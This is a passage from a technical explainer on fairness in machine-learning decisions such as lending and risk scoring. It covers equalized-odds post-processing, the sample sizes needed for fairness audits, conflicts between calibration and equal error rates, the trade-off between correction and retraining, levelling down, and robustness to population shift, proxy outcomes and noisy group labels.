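So far we have assumed that the bank knows the true proportions. Hardt and colleagues argue that the eight proportions in the yes/no case can be estimated very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. Sampling error matters when groups are small.

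Woodworth and colleagues give two reasons why exact parity cannot be the target. Equal rates in a sample almost never mean equal rates in the population. Equal rates may also be unattainable in the sample itself. For example, if one group has two repayers and another has three, the possible true positive rates under a deterministic rule are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so the rule can match them only by approving all the repayers or none.

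They therefore allow a tolerance α, and call a rule α-discriminatory if each error rate differs between the groups by at most α. They compare rates within each group and outcome because, if the definition used joint probabilities such as Pr(Ŷ = 1, A = 0, Y = 1), a rule could have any error rate on a very small group and still stay within the tolerance.

Their test flags a rule if the gap in the sample exceeds α/2. Let P_ya be the share of the population with outcome y in group a. If the number of people in the sample satisfies

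n > 16 · ln(32/δ) / (α² · min P_ya),

then with probability above 1 − δ the test clears a rule that has no gap and flags a rule whose gap is at least α. Rules with smaller gaps may get either verdict. Suppose that a minority makes up 2% of applicants and half of its members would repay, so the smallest share is 1%. With α = δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 4.1 million people, of whom about 41,000 would be in the smallest cell.

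This condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. By the usual normal approximation, about 1,500 people in the smallest cell would be enough to check one error rate near 50%, if the other group is much larger. That still requires a sample of about 150,000.

Real audits often have far less data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race in diabetes data for groups with 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. If both rates were near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 23 percentage points either way. One of the study's comparisons changed only the numerical settings under which a model ran. This changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the 0.05 criterion and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

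The word "certification" can mislead here. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a model passes if zero lies inside the confidence intervals for its disparities. A small sample gives wide intervals, so a model can pass because the auditor had too little data. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), an audit detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a detected gap as unresolved.

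### Choosing thresholds with a margin

A bank that wants a guarantee can choose its thresholds so that the true gap stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) does this by ranking scores. For equal opportunity, it sorts the repayers' scores in each group of the calibration set and uses one of those scores as the group's threshold.

Suppose that group a has n_a repayers and the threshold is the k_a-th lowest of their scores. Let Q_a be the share of all the group's repayers, including future ones, who score at or below that threshold. The bank does not know Q_a. For a continuous score, however, Q_a follows a Beta(k_a, n_a − k_a + 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the score itself. With 500 repayers and k_a = 100, for example, Q_a has a mean of about 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.018. The group's true positive rate is 1 − Q_a, so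 for any pair of ranks the bank can compute the chance that the gap exceeds the tolerance:

Pr( |Q_0 − Q_1| > α ).

The method keeps the threshold pairs for which the chance of too large a gap is at most δ, and picks the one with the lowest estimated error. For equalized odds, it also locates each threshold among the defaulters' sorted scores and limits the combined chance that either gap is too large.

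At α = δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 72 repayers in each group for equal opportunity, and at least 86 people in each of the four cells for equalized odds. But with only 72 repayers in each group, the only qualifying threshold pairs set both thresholds at the groups' lowest repayer scores or both at their highest, so the bank approves almost every repayer or almost none. A rule that approves about 80% of repayers needs roughly 490 repayers in each group, by a normal approximation.

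Picking the best of many candidates on the same data also weakens the guarantee, because one of them may look fair by chance. Li and colleagues compensate by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and an overall failure probability of 5%, the minimum sample size for equal opportunity rises from 72 to 162.

In a simulation with 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile of the gap in true positive rates was 0.079 for the proposed equalized-odds method, at a tolerance of 0.08, and 0.146 for the Hardt correction. Their accuracies were 55% and 47%, respectively, both worse than giving everyone the more common label, which would have been right 61% of the time with no gap. On census income data, tightening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.07 reduced the proposed method's accuracy from 84.5% to 51.2%. The average gap in true positive rates fell to 0.002,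 which suggests that the remaining thresholds treated nearly everybody alike.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, use a safety margin instead. They start from an estimated probability of the positive outcome and shift the decision boundary by an amount λ in the direction that reduces the gap. Their algorithm chooses the smallest shift for which the gap in the calibration set is at most α − ε. The margin ε is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample gap and the true gap differ by no more than ε for every possible λ at once. The true gap is therefore at most α with at least that probability, and the bank needs no further allowance for having searched over λ. The basic method controls a single gap, such as the one in equal opportunity, and has a version for decisions made without A.

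The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but its published constant is very large. For equal opportunity with α = δ = 0.05, the formula taken literally requires about 228 million repayers in each group. Hou and Zhang say that they did not look for the tightest constant, so the result is more useful as evidence that such a guarantee is possible than as a guide to how much data a bank needs. They also prove that if the tolerance is too small for the sample, then for some populations any rule that keeps the guarantee has an excess error that does not shrink towards zero.

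All of these certificates assume that future applicants come from the same distribution as the calibration set. They also require data on who would repay, which certificates for demographic parity do not need. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) calibrates its demographic-parity certificate on data without outcome labels.

### What the guarantee means for one person

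Equalized odds concerns group averages, so it guarantees nothing to an individual applicant. In the two-group example from the previous section, the correction withdrew loans from 80 people who would have repaid. *Attainability and Optimality* concludes that high-stakes decisions need finer criteria than group-level ones.

Parity between two groups can also hide large differences within them. Suppose that half of the repayers of each sex are young. Among these repayers, a bank could approve 80% of young women and 40% of older women, but 40% of young men and 80% of older men. The true positive rate would be 60% for both sexes, although young men who would repay would be half as likely to get a loan as young women who would. In an early version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a paper on tools that predict reoffending, Alexandra Chouldechova similarly warned that error rates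 can be equal for black and white defendants overall but unequal among those with similar criminal records.

### Equal error rates and calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share p of the people with score p turn out to be positive. A score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of being positive for both women and men. A score that satisfies equalized odds generally can't also be calibrated within groups.

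The conflict became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants, while later analyses found that its scores were about equally well calibrated for black and white defendants. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a calibrated score can have the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the same share of positives). Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judgements as well as algorithms.

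Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Let μ be a group's base rate, c_fp the average score of its negatives, and c_fn the average of one minus the score among its positives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to μ, so

μ · (1 − c_fn) + (1 − μ) · c_fp = μ, and therefore c_fn = ((1 − μ)/μ) · c_fp.

With these two error rates as axes, this is a line through the origin whose slope depends only on the base rate. The slope is 1/4 for the women in the lending example, of whom 80% would repay, and 1 for the men, of whom 50% would repay. These lines meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the conflict disappears.

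Pleiss and colleagues show that a calibrated score can still equalise one kind of error between groups in many cases. The best way is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with the group's average. They expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care and criminal justice.

A related conflict affects yes/no decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal error rates clash with predictive parity, under which a positive decision is equally likely to be right in every group. If PPV_a is the share of approved applicants in group a who repay, then

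PPV_a / (1 − PPV_a) = (TPR_a / FPR_a) · p_a / (1 − p_a).

When two groups have equal error rates, the group that repays more often has the higher positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay. After the score-based correction in the lending example, both sexes have a false positive rate of 0.4 and a true positive rate of 0.9, but 90% of the approved women repay, compared with 69% of the approved men. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, when the groups have equal base rates and when the rule makes no false positives.

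Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a partial solution, which is to require that the score be calibrated and that the decisions based on it have equal error rates. This works at a common cutoff c if, in every group, approved applicants repay at a rate of at least c and refused applicants would repay at a rate below c. In the lending example, 40% of the refused women and 14% of the refused men would have repaid. The bank can therefore issue a calibrated score with the values 0.90 and 0.40 for women and 0.69 and 0.14 for men. Any cutoff above 0.40 and up to 0.69 then gives decisions with equal error rates. A lender who needs an 82% repayment rate could not use this score, because only 69% of the approved men repay. Reich and Vijaykumar used this method to remove the error disparities in COMPAS's classifications while keeping its scores calibrated,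 but the method does not achieve predictive parity.

These results take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who change their behaviour in response to how an institution will classify them. The institution equalises error rates by randomised post-processing, then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold, but the same decision may have different consequences depending on a person's group.

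### Two causes that look the same

A reader also cannot tell from equal error rates why the original model treated the groups differently. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented scenarios, in which A and Y take the values −1 and 1 and the two groups are the same size.

In Scenario I, the bank sees a feature X₁ that reveals the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. It also sees X₂, a record of financial behaviour, which equals Y plus standard normal noise. The repayment rate is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. The best unconstrained score is R* = X₁ + X₂, which raises or lowers each applicant's score according to group. The best equalized-odds score is X₂ alone, so the correction stops the bank from profiling.

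In Scenario II, the bank sees only the applicant's wealth, X₃. Wealth differs between the groups, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The best unconstrained score, R* = X₃, does not use group membership, A, but it violates equalized odds. The corrected score is X₃ − A, so the correction introduces an adjustment for group membership, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

The numbers in the two scenarios agree exactly. In Scenario I, R* is normally distributed around a + y for people in group a with outcome y, and Bayes' rule gives

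Pr(Y = 1 | R* = r, A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)).

The group a cancels out of the formula. Scenario II uses the same formula for the effect of wealth on repayment, and in each group it gives wealth the distribution that R* has in Scenario I. The two scenarios therefore have the same joint distribution of outcome, group, original score and corrected score.

An auditor who sees only those four quantities must reach the same verdict on both banks, even with unlimited data. Seeing the features helps little unless the auditor knows what they mean, because one dataset containing X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ fits either causal explanation. The auditor has to find out how the features came about, for example whether wealth itself affects repayment or is only a proxy for group membership.

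## What the correction costs, compared with retraining

A bank that corrects a frozen model can use only the model's output and A, while retraining would let it use every feature in the application. The bank can lose nothing from this restriction or lose all of the model's value, depending on how much useful information the output contains.

### A classifier that copies the group

Woodworth and colleagues constructed an extreme case. Half of all people have Y = 1, and the model sees one feature X besides A. A equals Y with probability 1 − ε, and X equals Y with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/4. X and A are independent given Y.

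At ε = 0.1, A matches the outcome 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time. The population then consists of four kinds of people:

| A | X | Share of people | Chance that Y = 1 | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 97% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 69% | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 13% | 31% | No |
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 3% | No |

The most accurate classifier predicts yes whenever the chance of yes is above 50%, which happens exactly when A = 1. Its prediction therefore always equals A, whatever X is, and is wrong 10% of the time. Its false and true positive rates are (1, 1) in group 1 and (0, 0) in group 0, the largest possible gap.

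If the bank freezes this classifier and applies the Hardt correction, the derived predictor's only information about a person is their group, because the classifier's output equals A. Equalized odds rules out using that information, so each group's parallelogram collapses to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The corrected rule must give everyone the same probability of a positive prediction, and its error rate is 50% whatever that probability is.

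A bank that retrains can say yes when X = 1. This rule errs 20% of the time and satisfies equalized odds, because X is independent of A given Y. It is also the most accurate rule that does, because in this example equalized odds requires treating the two groups alike at each value of X. Better features widen the gap between this rule and the corrected classifier. At ε = 0.01, the original classifier errs 1% of the time, the rule based on X 2%, and the corrected classifier still 50%.

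### What a fuller output would allow

Suppose the same model output the probabilities in the table instead of a yes or no. The bank could then set a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0. In group 1, people with a 97% chance would pass and those with a 69% chance would not, while in group 0, those with a 31% chance would pass and those with a 3% chance would not. In both groups, the people who pass are those with X = 1, so post-processing recovers the rule that errs 20% of the time, without retraining or a coin toss.

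The results of a correction therefore depend on the interface as well as the model. If two companies bought access to the same model and applied the same fairness constraint, the one that received scores could have an error rate of 20%, while the one that received only decisions could have an error rate of 50%. A customer who receives only the text of a language model's answer is in the same position as the company without scores.

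A model with a numerical output can still lack the information the correction needs. Woodworth and colleagues show that the correction also fails for a model trained on the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, because the best predictor under that loss is again a copy of A, coded as −1 and 1. Training on squared loss favours accurate probabilities, but the correction can still fail if the model may use only one feature. At ε = 0.1 such a model uses A and outputs 0.8 · A + 0.1, which takes only two values. After correction it can do no better than output 0.5 for everybody, with a mean squared error of 0.25, while a one-feature model based on X would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.16. A tight limit on the total size of a linear model's weights has the same effect. Developers often impose such limits to keep a model from fitting noise in a finite dataset.

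Another remedy gives the correction access to the features again. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, keep the frozen prediction f(X) and train a second model g, whose output they add to it. They choose g to minimise

L(f(X) + g(X), f(X)) + λ · L_a(f(X) + g(X)).

The first term keeps the adjusted prediction close to the frozen model's, L_a measures unfairness, and λ sets the balance between them. On income, German credit and COMPAS data, this "fairness adjuster" reached about the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that trains the model against a second model trained to recover A. For ordinary linear regression with a convex fairness penalty, Eberhard and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same model.

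Access to the features would also help the bank in the copying example. Among all rules that satisfy equalized odds there, the rule based on X matches the frozen classifier's decisions most often, in 74% of cases. But an adjuster that uses the features is not a derived predictor. Whoever runs it needs the full application for every decision and has in effect trained a second model.

### Combining training and correction

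Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to account for fairness, but they keep the correction as a second step. They train a model under an approximate equalized-odds constraint on half of the data, then correct it on the other half.

The correction adds little error at that point because little disparity remains. If a classifier's error rates differ between two groups by at most α, correcting them exactly adds at most α to its overall error. This is because a derived predictor can give both groups the higher of the two false positive rates and the lower of the two true positive rates, which worsens neither group's rates by more than α. In the copying example α is 1, so the bound is uninformative. In the two-group example from earlier sections, the bound is 20 percentage points, and the correction added 7.5.

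The second step also makes the fairness guarantee more reliable. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it in the population, and a more flexible model class allows a larger violation. The correction sets only four probabilities, so the remaining gap does not depend on the model's complexity.

Training under the constraint can be very hard, however. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Woodworth and colleagues prove that nearly matching the best linear predictor whose yes/no decisions satisfy equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case. They propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which restricts only variances and covariances:

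Cov(R, A) · Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) · Cov(Y, A).

For this criterion and squared loss, a bank can first fit the best linear score and then correct it using only the score and the protected attribute A, and its loss will be no higher than if it had retrained the model.

### The evidence from 11,000 models

The copying example proves that the correction can fail badly. Cruz and Hardt tested whether it does on real data. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment) and a medical dataset of how much care people use.

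They compared 20 pairings of learning algorithm and fairness method. Four were plain models (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), and the other 16 combined these with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. For each pairing they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per scenario. The five census tasks were each run with four racial groups and again with two. With the medical dataset, this made 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

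Directly comparing models that differ in both accuracy and equalized-odds gap is misleading. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.20, while model B, trained for fairness, has an accuracy of 76% and a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. B's smaller gap could come from a good fairness method or from starting with a better or worse underlying score than A.

Cruz and Hardt distinguish between these explanations with a step they call unprocessing. They take B's score, drop the fairness constraint and choose the threshold for each group that minimizes loss. If this raises B's accuracy to 78%, B's score is less accurate than A's, and Cruz and Hardt would expect a corrected version of A to be at least as accurate as B at a gap of 0.05. Unprocessing is equivalent to their relaxed correction with an infinite tolerance r.

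For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate. They then corrected that model to every tolerance from zero up to its gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all the original models on separate test data. In every scenario, the corrected model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals.

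On three of the five census tasks in the main experiment, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. In those cases, the method helped by producing a more accurate score, which Cruz and Hardt could then correct to any tolerance. They suggest that the extra computation some fairness methods use may be one reason for the higher accuracy.

Some scenarios were easy tests because there was little disparity to correct. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 on two of them. The medical data covered about 49,000 people, and its confidence intervals were wide. The main experiment with four groups is stronger evidence because the gaps were larger and each dataset had at least 600,000 records.

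### Why both results hold

Woodworth and colleagues prove that some models lose nearly all their predictive value under correction, while Cruz and Hardt found no such model among the best performers on their datasets. The results differ because the copying classifier outputs a label that discards the information in X, while gradient boosting, which produced the most accurate model on every census task, outputs a score that is probably close to the true probability on tabular data. By the near-optimality bound in the previous section, correcting such a score gives nearly the same performance as the best equalized-odds rule.

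Cruz and Hardt therefore advise training the best unconstrained model available and then setting thresholds by group. This is of limited help to a bank that has bought one frozen model from a vendor. Cruz and Hardt chose the best of 1,000 models, while the bank has to correct the one it has, even if that model ignored a useful feature or performs poorly.

They also did not test images or text. A model that reads raw pixels or words may produce scores much further from the true probabilities than gradient boosting does on a census table, so their results do not show that a correction would work as well there.

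### Later tests

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) supports Cruz and Hardt's findings under harsher conditions. It compares fairness methods on differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real dataset while limiting what anyone can learn about a person in it. Post-processing remained reliable on these data, while pre-processing and in-processing were more fragile. Tuning two of the in-processing methods improved some trade-offs but did not change the overall ranking.

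Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 model-dataset combinations that began with a demographic parity gap above 0.2, but increased it in three of the four that began below 0.05. The five failures in the high-disparity group all reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on held-out data instead of the training data. These failures therefore mostly show the risk of using small groups and poor calibration data. Narla did not compare the tool with retraining.

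Zhang and colleagues tested a combination much like the one Woodworth and colleagues recommend. On exam and income data, they trained a model with an in-processing method until its equalized-odds gap fell below a threshold between 0.10 and 0.20, and then post-processed it. The combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. Their explanation is that in-processing takes more computation but acts on bias in the model's representation, while post-processing adjusts the outputs and leaves that bias in place.

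*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the opposite view, describing in-processing as typically achieving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the model optimises both together. Training with full access to the features can in principle always do at least as well as a correction, but an algorithm may not find the best model. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, none of the methods they tried did better than the corrected model.

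### Making one group worse off

Even a correction that performs no worse than retraining may be a bad idea. In the two-group example, equalized odds achieved equality by making decisions worse for the better-served group without improving them for the other, which philosophers call levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate the objection with an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first change the least certain "low risk" labels of Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital can close it only by changing some white patients' labels from "high risk" to "low risk". More cancers among white patients then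 go unnoticed, without any benefit to Black patients.

Common methods lead to this result because parity does not specify the level at which the groups should be equal, so developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the labels the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Raising the worse-served group to the other's level would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more. Developers may also fail to notice the harm because many fairness reports give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

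Retraining can also cause levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues showed this with Fairlearn's quick-start example, which imposes the constraint during training, and with an AIF360 example that reweights the training data. In both, the gap closed partly because the better-served group's rates fell. The problem therefore comes from making parity the goal, regardless of the stage at which it is enforced.

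They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach a set floor. A bank can also impose these on a frozen model. In the two-group example, a 70% floor on the true positive rate leaves group 0 unchanged and raises the share of group 1's repayers who get a loan from 60% to 70%. Overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 70% under equalized odds. However, the bank approves 40% of group 1's defaulters instead of 20%, and the groups' error rates still differ.

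Mittelstadt and colleagues leave open that levelling down may be justified in some cases. A strict egalitarian, who values equality even when nobody gains from it, could accept levelling down. Anyone else has to identify another benefit that outweighs the harm, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers rarely measure what they would need to show this.

### Who pays for uncertainty

In their credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by arguing that it gives decision makers an incentive to predict better, because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to them.

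The two-group example shows how the incentive works. Suppose group 1 makes up only 10% of applicants, and the bank could learn to predict that group's outcomes as well as group 0's. Without a fairness constraint, this would raise overall accuracy from 83.5% to 85%, which may not justify the effort. Under equalized odds, it would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%, because the group with the worst predictions limits accuracy for everyone.

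This defence works best when the decision maker bears the loss and can reduce it. A lender loses profit when it refuses people who would repay, although those people lose too. In cancer screening, the patients whose cancer the system misses suffer most of the harm, and they cannot wait for a better model.

The defence is weaker still when the model is frozen, because the bank cannot respond to the incentive by improving the model itself. It can still switch vendors or press its current vendor for a better model, but until it gets one, creditworthy applicants in the better-served group keep losing loans.

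## When the population, the labels or the group records are wrong

A bank that keeps a frozen model may also keep its correction for years, and later applicants will differ from those in the calibration set. The bank's records of who repaid and who belongs to which group can also be wrong.

### A change in how many people repay

Repayment rates change with the economy, often by different amounts in different groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where only these rates change. The share of repayers in a group may rise or fall, but the mix of features among its repayers stays the same, as does the mix among its defaulters. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | A = a) may change, while the distribution of X given Y and A stays fixed.

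Under this assumption, equalized odds still holds exactly in the new population. If the new repayers resemble the old ones, a fixed rule approves the same share of them, however many there are. The same is true of defaulters, so the error rates don't change and remain equal across groups. This also holds for a randomized rule, because its probabilities depend only on the model's output and the group.

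Demographic parity has no such protection, because a group's approval rate, TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p), changes with the repayment rate p whenever the rule is informative. Suppose that the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups and that half of each group would repay. The bank then approves 50% of each group. If the repayment rate in group 1 rises to 70%, the bank approves

0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 62%

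of that group and still 50% of the other. A gap of 12 percentage points has opened although the bank changed nothing. Predictive parity fails too, because 90% of the approved people in group 1 now repay, compared with 80% in group 0.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can hold both before and after such a change only in special cases. Either the rule approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, or the changes in the two groups balance exactly. If Δ_a is the change in group a's repayment rate, the balance condition is

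Δ_0 · (TPR_0 − FPR_0) = Δ_1 · (TPR_1 − FPR_1).

In the example, group 0's repayment rate would also have to rise by exactly 20 points.

Equalized odds still holds, but the corrected rule may no longer be the most accurate one that satisfies it. In the two-group example from earlier sections, the correction put both groups at (0.2, 0.6), the most accurate choice when half of the people would repay. If 70% of each group would repay, that point gives an accuracy of 66%, while approving everybody gives 70% and also satisfies equalized odds. The bank should therefore solve the linear program again when repayment rates change, even if the groups' error rates are still equal.

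### Tracking the change without new labels

A lender may wait a year or two to learn who repaid. Under the same assumption it can estimate the new repayment rate much sooner, because it already knows the error rates and can observe how many people it approves. Solving the approval formula for p gives

p = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, an approval rate of 62% gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7, which is correct. Asiaee and Aryan use similar reasoning to estimate a rule's accuracy in the new population from old labels and new unlabelled cases.

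The formula returns a number whether or not the assumption holds, so it cannot test the assumption, but the full set of scores allows a partial test. If only the repayment rate has changed, the group's new scores must be a mixture of the old repayers' and old defaulters' scores in some proportion. If no proportion fits well, something else has changed. A good fit is weaker evidence, because other changes can produce the same mixture.

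When a group's repayment rate rises from 50% to 70%, Bayes' rule turns an old score of 0.3 into 0.5. A bank that updates its scores this way also has to convert the group's threshold. If it leaves the threshold at 0.5, it will start approving people it used to refuse, but only in that group, and equalized odds will fail.

In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however large the shift was, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also built a method that restores demographic parity by estimating the new repayment rates and resetting the thresholds. In one test on census income data, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulated test, it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, so a bank has to choose which criterion to maintain. All these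 tests created the shift by resampling and held the features of each group's positives and negatives fixed. They confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations change in this way.

### Changes that break equalized odds

Equalized odds can fail when the makeup of a group's repayers or defaulters changes. In the age example from the section on guarantees, the bank approved 80% of young women and older men but only 40% of older women and young men. The true positive rate was 60% for both sexes because half of the repayers of each sex were young. If young people come to make up three quarters of the repayers of each sex, the rate becomes 70% for women and 50% for men, even though the rule and each individual's chance of a loan are the same as before.

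In this example, an increase in young applicants is enough to cause the problem, even if nobody becomes more or less likely to repay. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Applicants may also learn which features raise their scores, or a credit bureau may start recording rent payments, which could improve one group's credit files more than the other's.

A recession is harder to classify. It lowers repayment rates, which alone would not disturb equalized odds. But it may also cause defaults among people who had steady jobs and clean records a year earlier, and the model will give many of them high scores. The false positive rate then rises most in the group that lost the most jobs. Asiaee and Aryan consider their assumption most plausible when a change comes from baseline risk or exposure and the link between features and outcomes is stable. It is therefore safer for a disease that spreads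 without changing its symptoms than for a loan portfolio in a downturn.

A change in the relative size of the groups does no harm if each group's own distribution stays the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, turn this fact into a definition of fairness. If group 1 makes up a share π of all repayers, the bank approves a share

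TPR_0 + π · (TPR_1 − TPR_0)

of repayers overall. This is constant in π exactly when the two rates are equal, so equal opportunity means that the overall rate does not depend on the mix of groups. In the original lending example, the rate would fall from 90% to 60% as the repayers went from all women to all men. The result covers changes in the mix of groups and gives no protection against the age example above.

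### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome, but the calibration set may contain only a proxy for that outcome. For example, a court that wants to know who will reoffend has records only of whom the police arrested again. A bank observes repayment only for the people it approved and has to guess whether the rest would have repaid.

Suppose a risk tool covers two groups of 1,000 people each, and half of each group reoffends. The police arrest every reoffender in group 1 but only 80% of those in group 0. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of people with a new arrest and 20% of those without one, so it satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcome.

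In group 0, the 600 people without a new arrest include 100 who did reoffend. If the tool flags these 100 at the same rate as other reoffenders, they receive 80 of the 120 flags given to the 600. The other 40 flags fall on the 500 people who did not reoffend. The actual false positive rate is then 8% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, so someone who did not reoffend is two and a half times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 0. Collecting more arrest records would never reveal this, because the recorded rates are equal. An auditor needs separate evidence of how often offences go unrecorded in each group.

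### When a prediction replaces the outcome

Some systems impose parity on predicted outcomes because the true ones are not yet known. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, measured how much true disparity remains under this approach. A planner divides a limited budget among people by giving person i a share z_i between 0 and 1, which produces a benefit of y_i · z_i. The planner knows only ŷ_i, a prediction of y_i. A linear program maximises the total predicted benefit while keeping the average predicted benefit equal across two groups, a form of demographic parity.

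The problem appears even with one person in each group and a budget of 1. Suppose the true values are 2 and 1 and the model predicts 1.8 and 1.2. The planner equalises the predicted benefits at 0.72 by giving the first person 0.4 and the second 0.6, but the true benefits are then 0.8 and 0.6.

Osei trained a model to predict income from the 2018 American Community Survey, without using race, and set a budget that covered 30% of the population. The constraint reduced the gap in true benefit between white and Black respondents from $19,112 to $6,577 in California (34.4% remained) and from $16,357 to $5,846 in Texas (35.7% remained). The predicted gap was zero in both states, so an auditor who looked only at predictions would have missed the remaining gap.

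In simulations with a fixed amount of prediction error, increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 did not reduce the average gap, which stayed between 0.013 and 0.016, but did reduce the scatter around it. The gap grew with the size of the prediction error and then levelled off, because nobody's share can fall below zero or exceed a full share.

The gap persists because the predictions were miscalibrated within groups. If they had been calibrated, equal predicted benefits would have meant nearly equal true benefits in a large population. In the census data, the Black respondents who received funds must have earned less, relative to their predictions, than the white respondents who did. A planner with a sample of true outcomes for each group could look for this miscalibration and correct much of it.

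Osei studied demographic parity for a continuous benefit and left equal opportunity for later work, so the one-third figure does not apply to the Hardt correction. But a bank makes a similar substitution if it fills in refused applicants' missing outcomes with its model's own predictions and then calibrates the correction on the completed data.

### Setting the rule with unreliable group records

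The correction also requires each person's group label. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) give the example of American credit card companies, which could not ask applicants about their race but had to prove that their decisions did not discriminate. Such a company might infer race from other data, buy the information, or ask people to volunteer it, but some of the resulting labels will be wrong.

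Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, examine what happens if the bank sets the Hardt correction with noisy group labels but knows each person's true group when it applies the rule. They prove that neither of the two gaps in error rates can grow if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same outcome and the same true group, errors in the group label are unrelated to the model's decisions.
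- For each outcome, the share of group 0 with a wrong label and the share of group 1 with a wrong label add up to at most 100%, and each share is below 100%.

If the two shares add up to less than 100%, any existing gap gets strictly smaller. This condition is lenient, because it allows nearly half of the labels in each group to be wrong.

The two-group example shows why noise weakens the correction without reversing it. The model's rates were (0.1, 0.8) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.6) in group 1. If a random 20% of the group labels are wrong, each recorded group contains some members of the other, and the recorded rates become (0.12, 0.76) and (0.18, 0.64). The groups look more alike than they are, so the linear program makes a smaller change. It keeps a yes in group 0 with probability 0.81 and changes a no to a yes with probability 0.09.

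| | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own decisions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 77.5% |
| Correction set with 20% wrong labels | 0.07 | 0.03 | 72.6% |
| Correction set with true labels | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |

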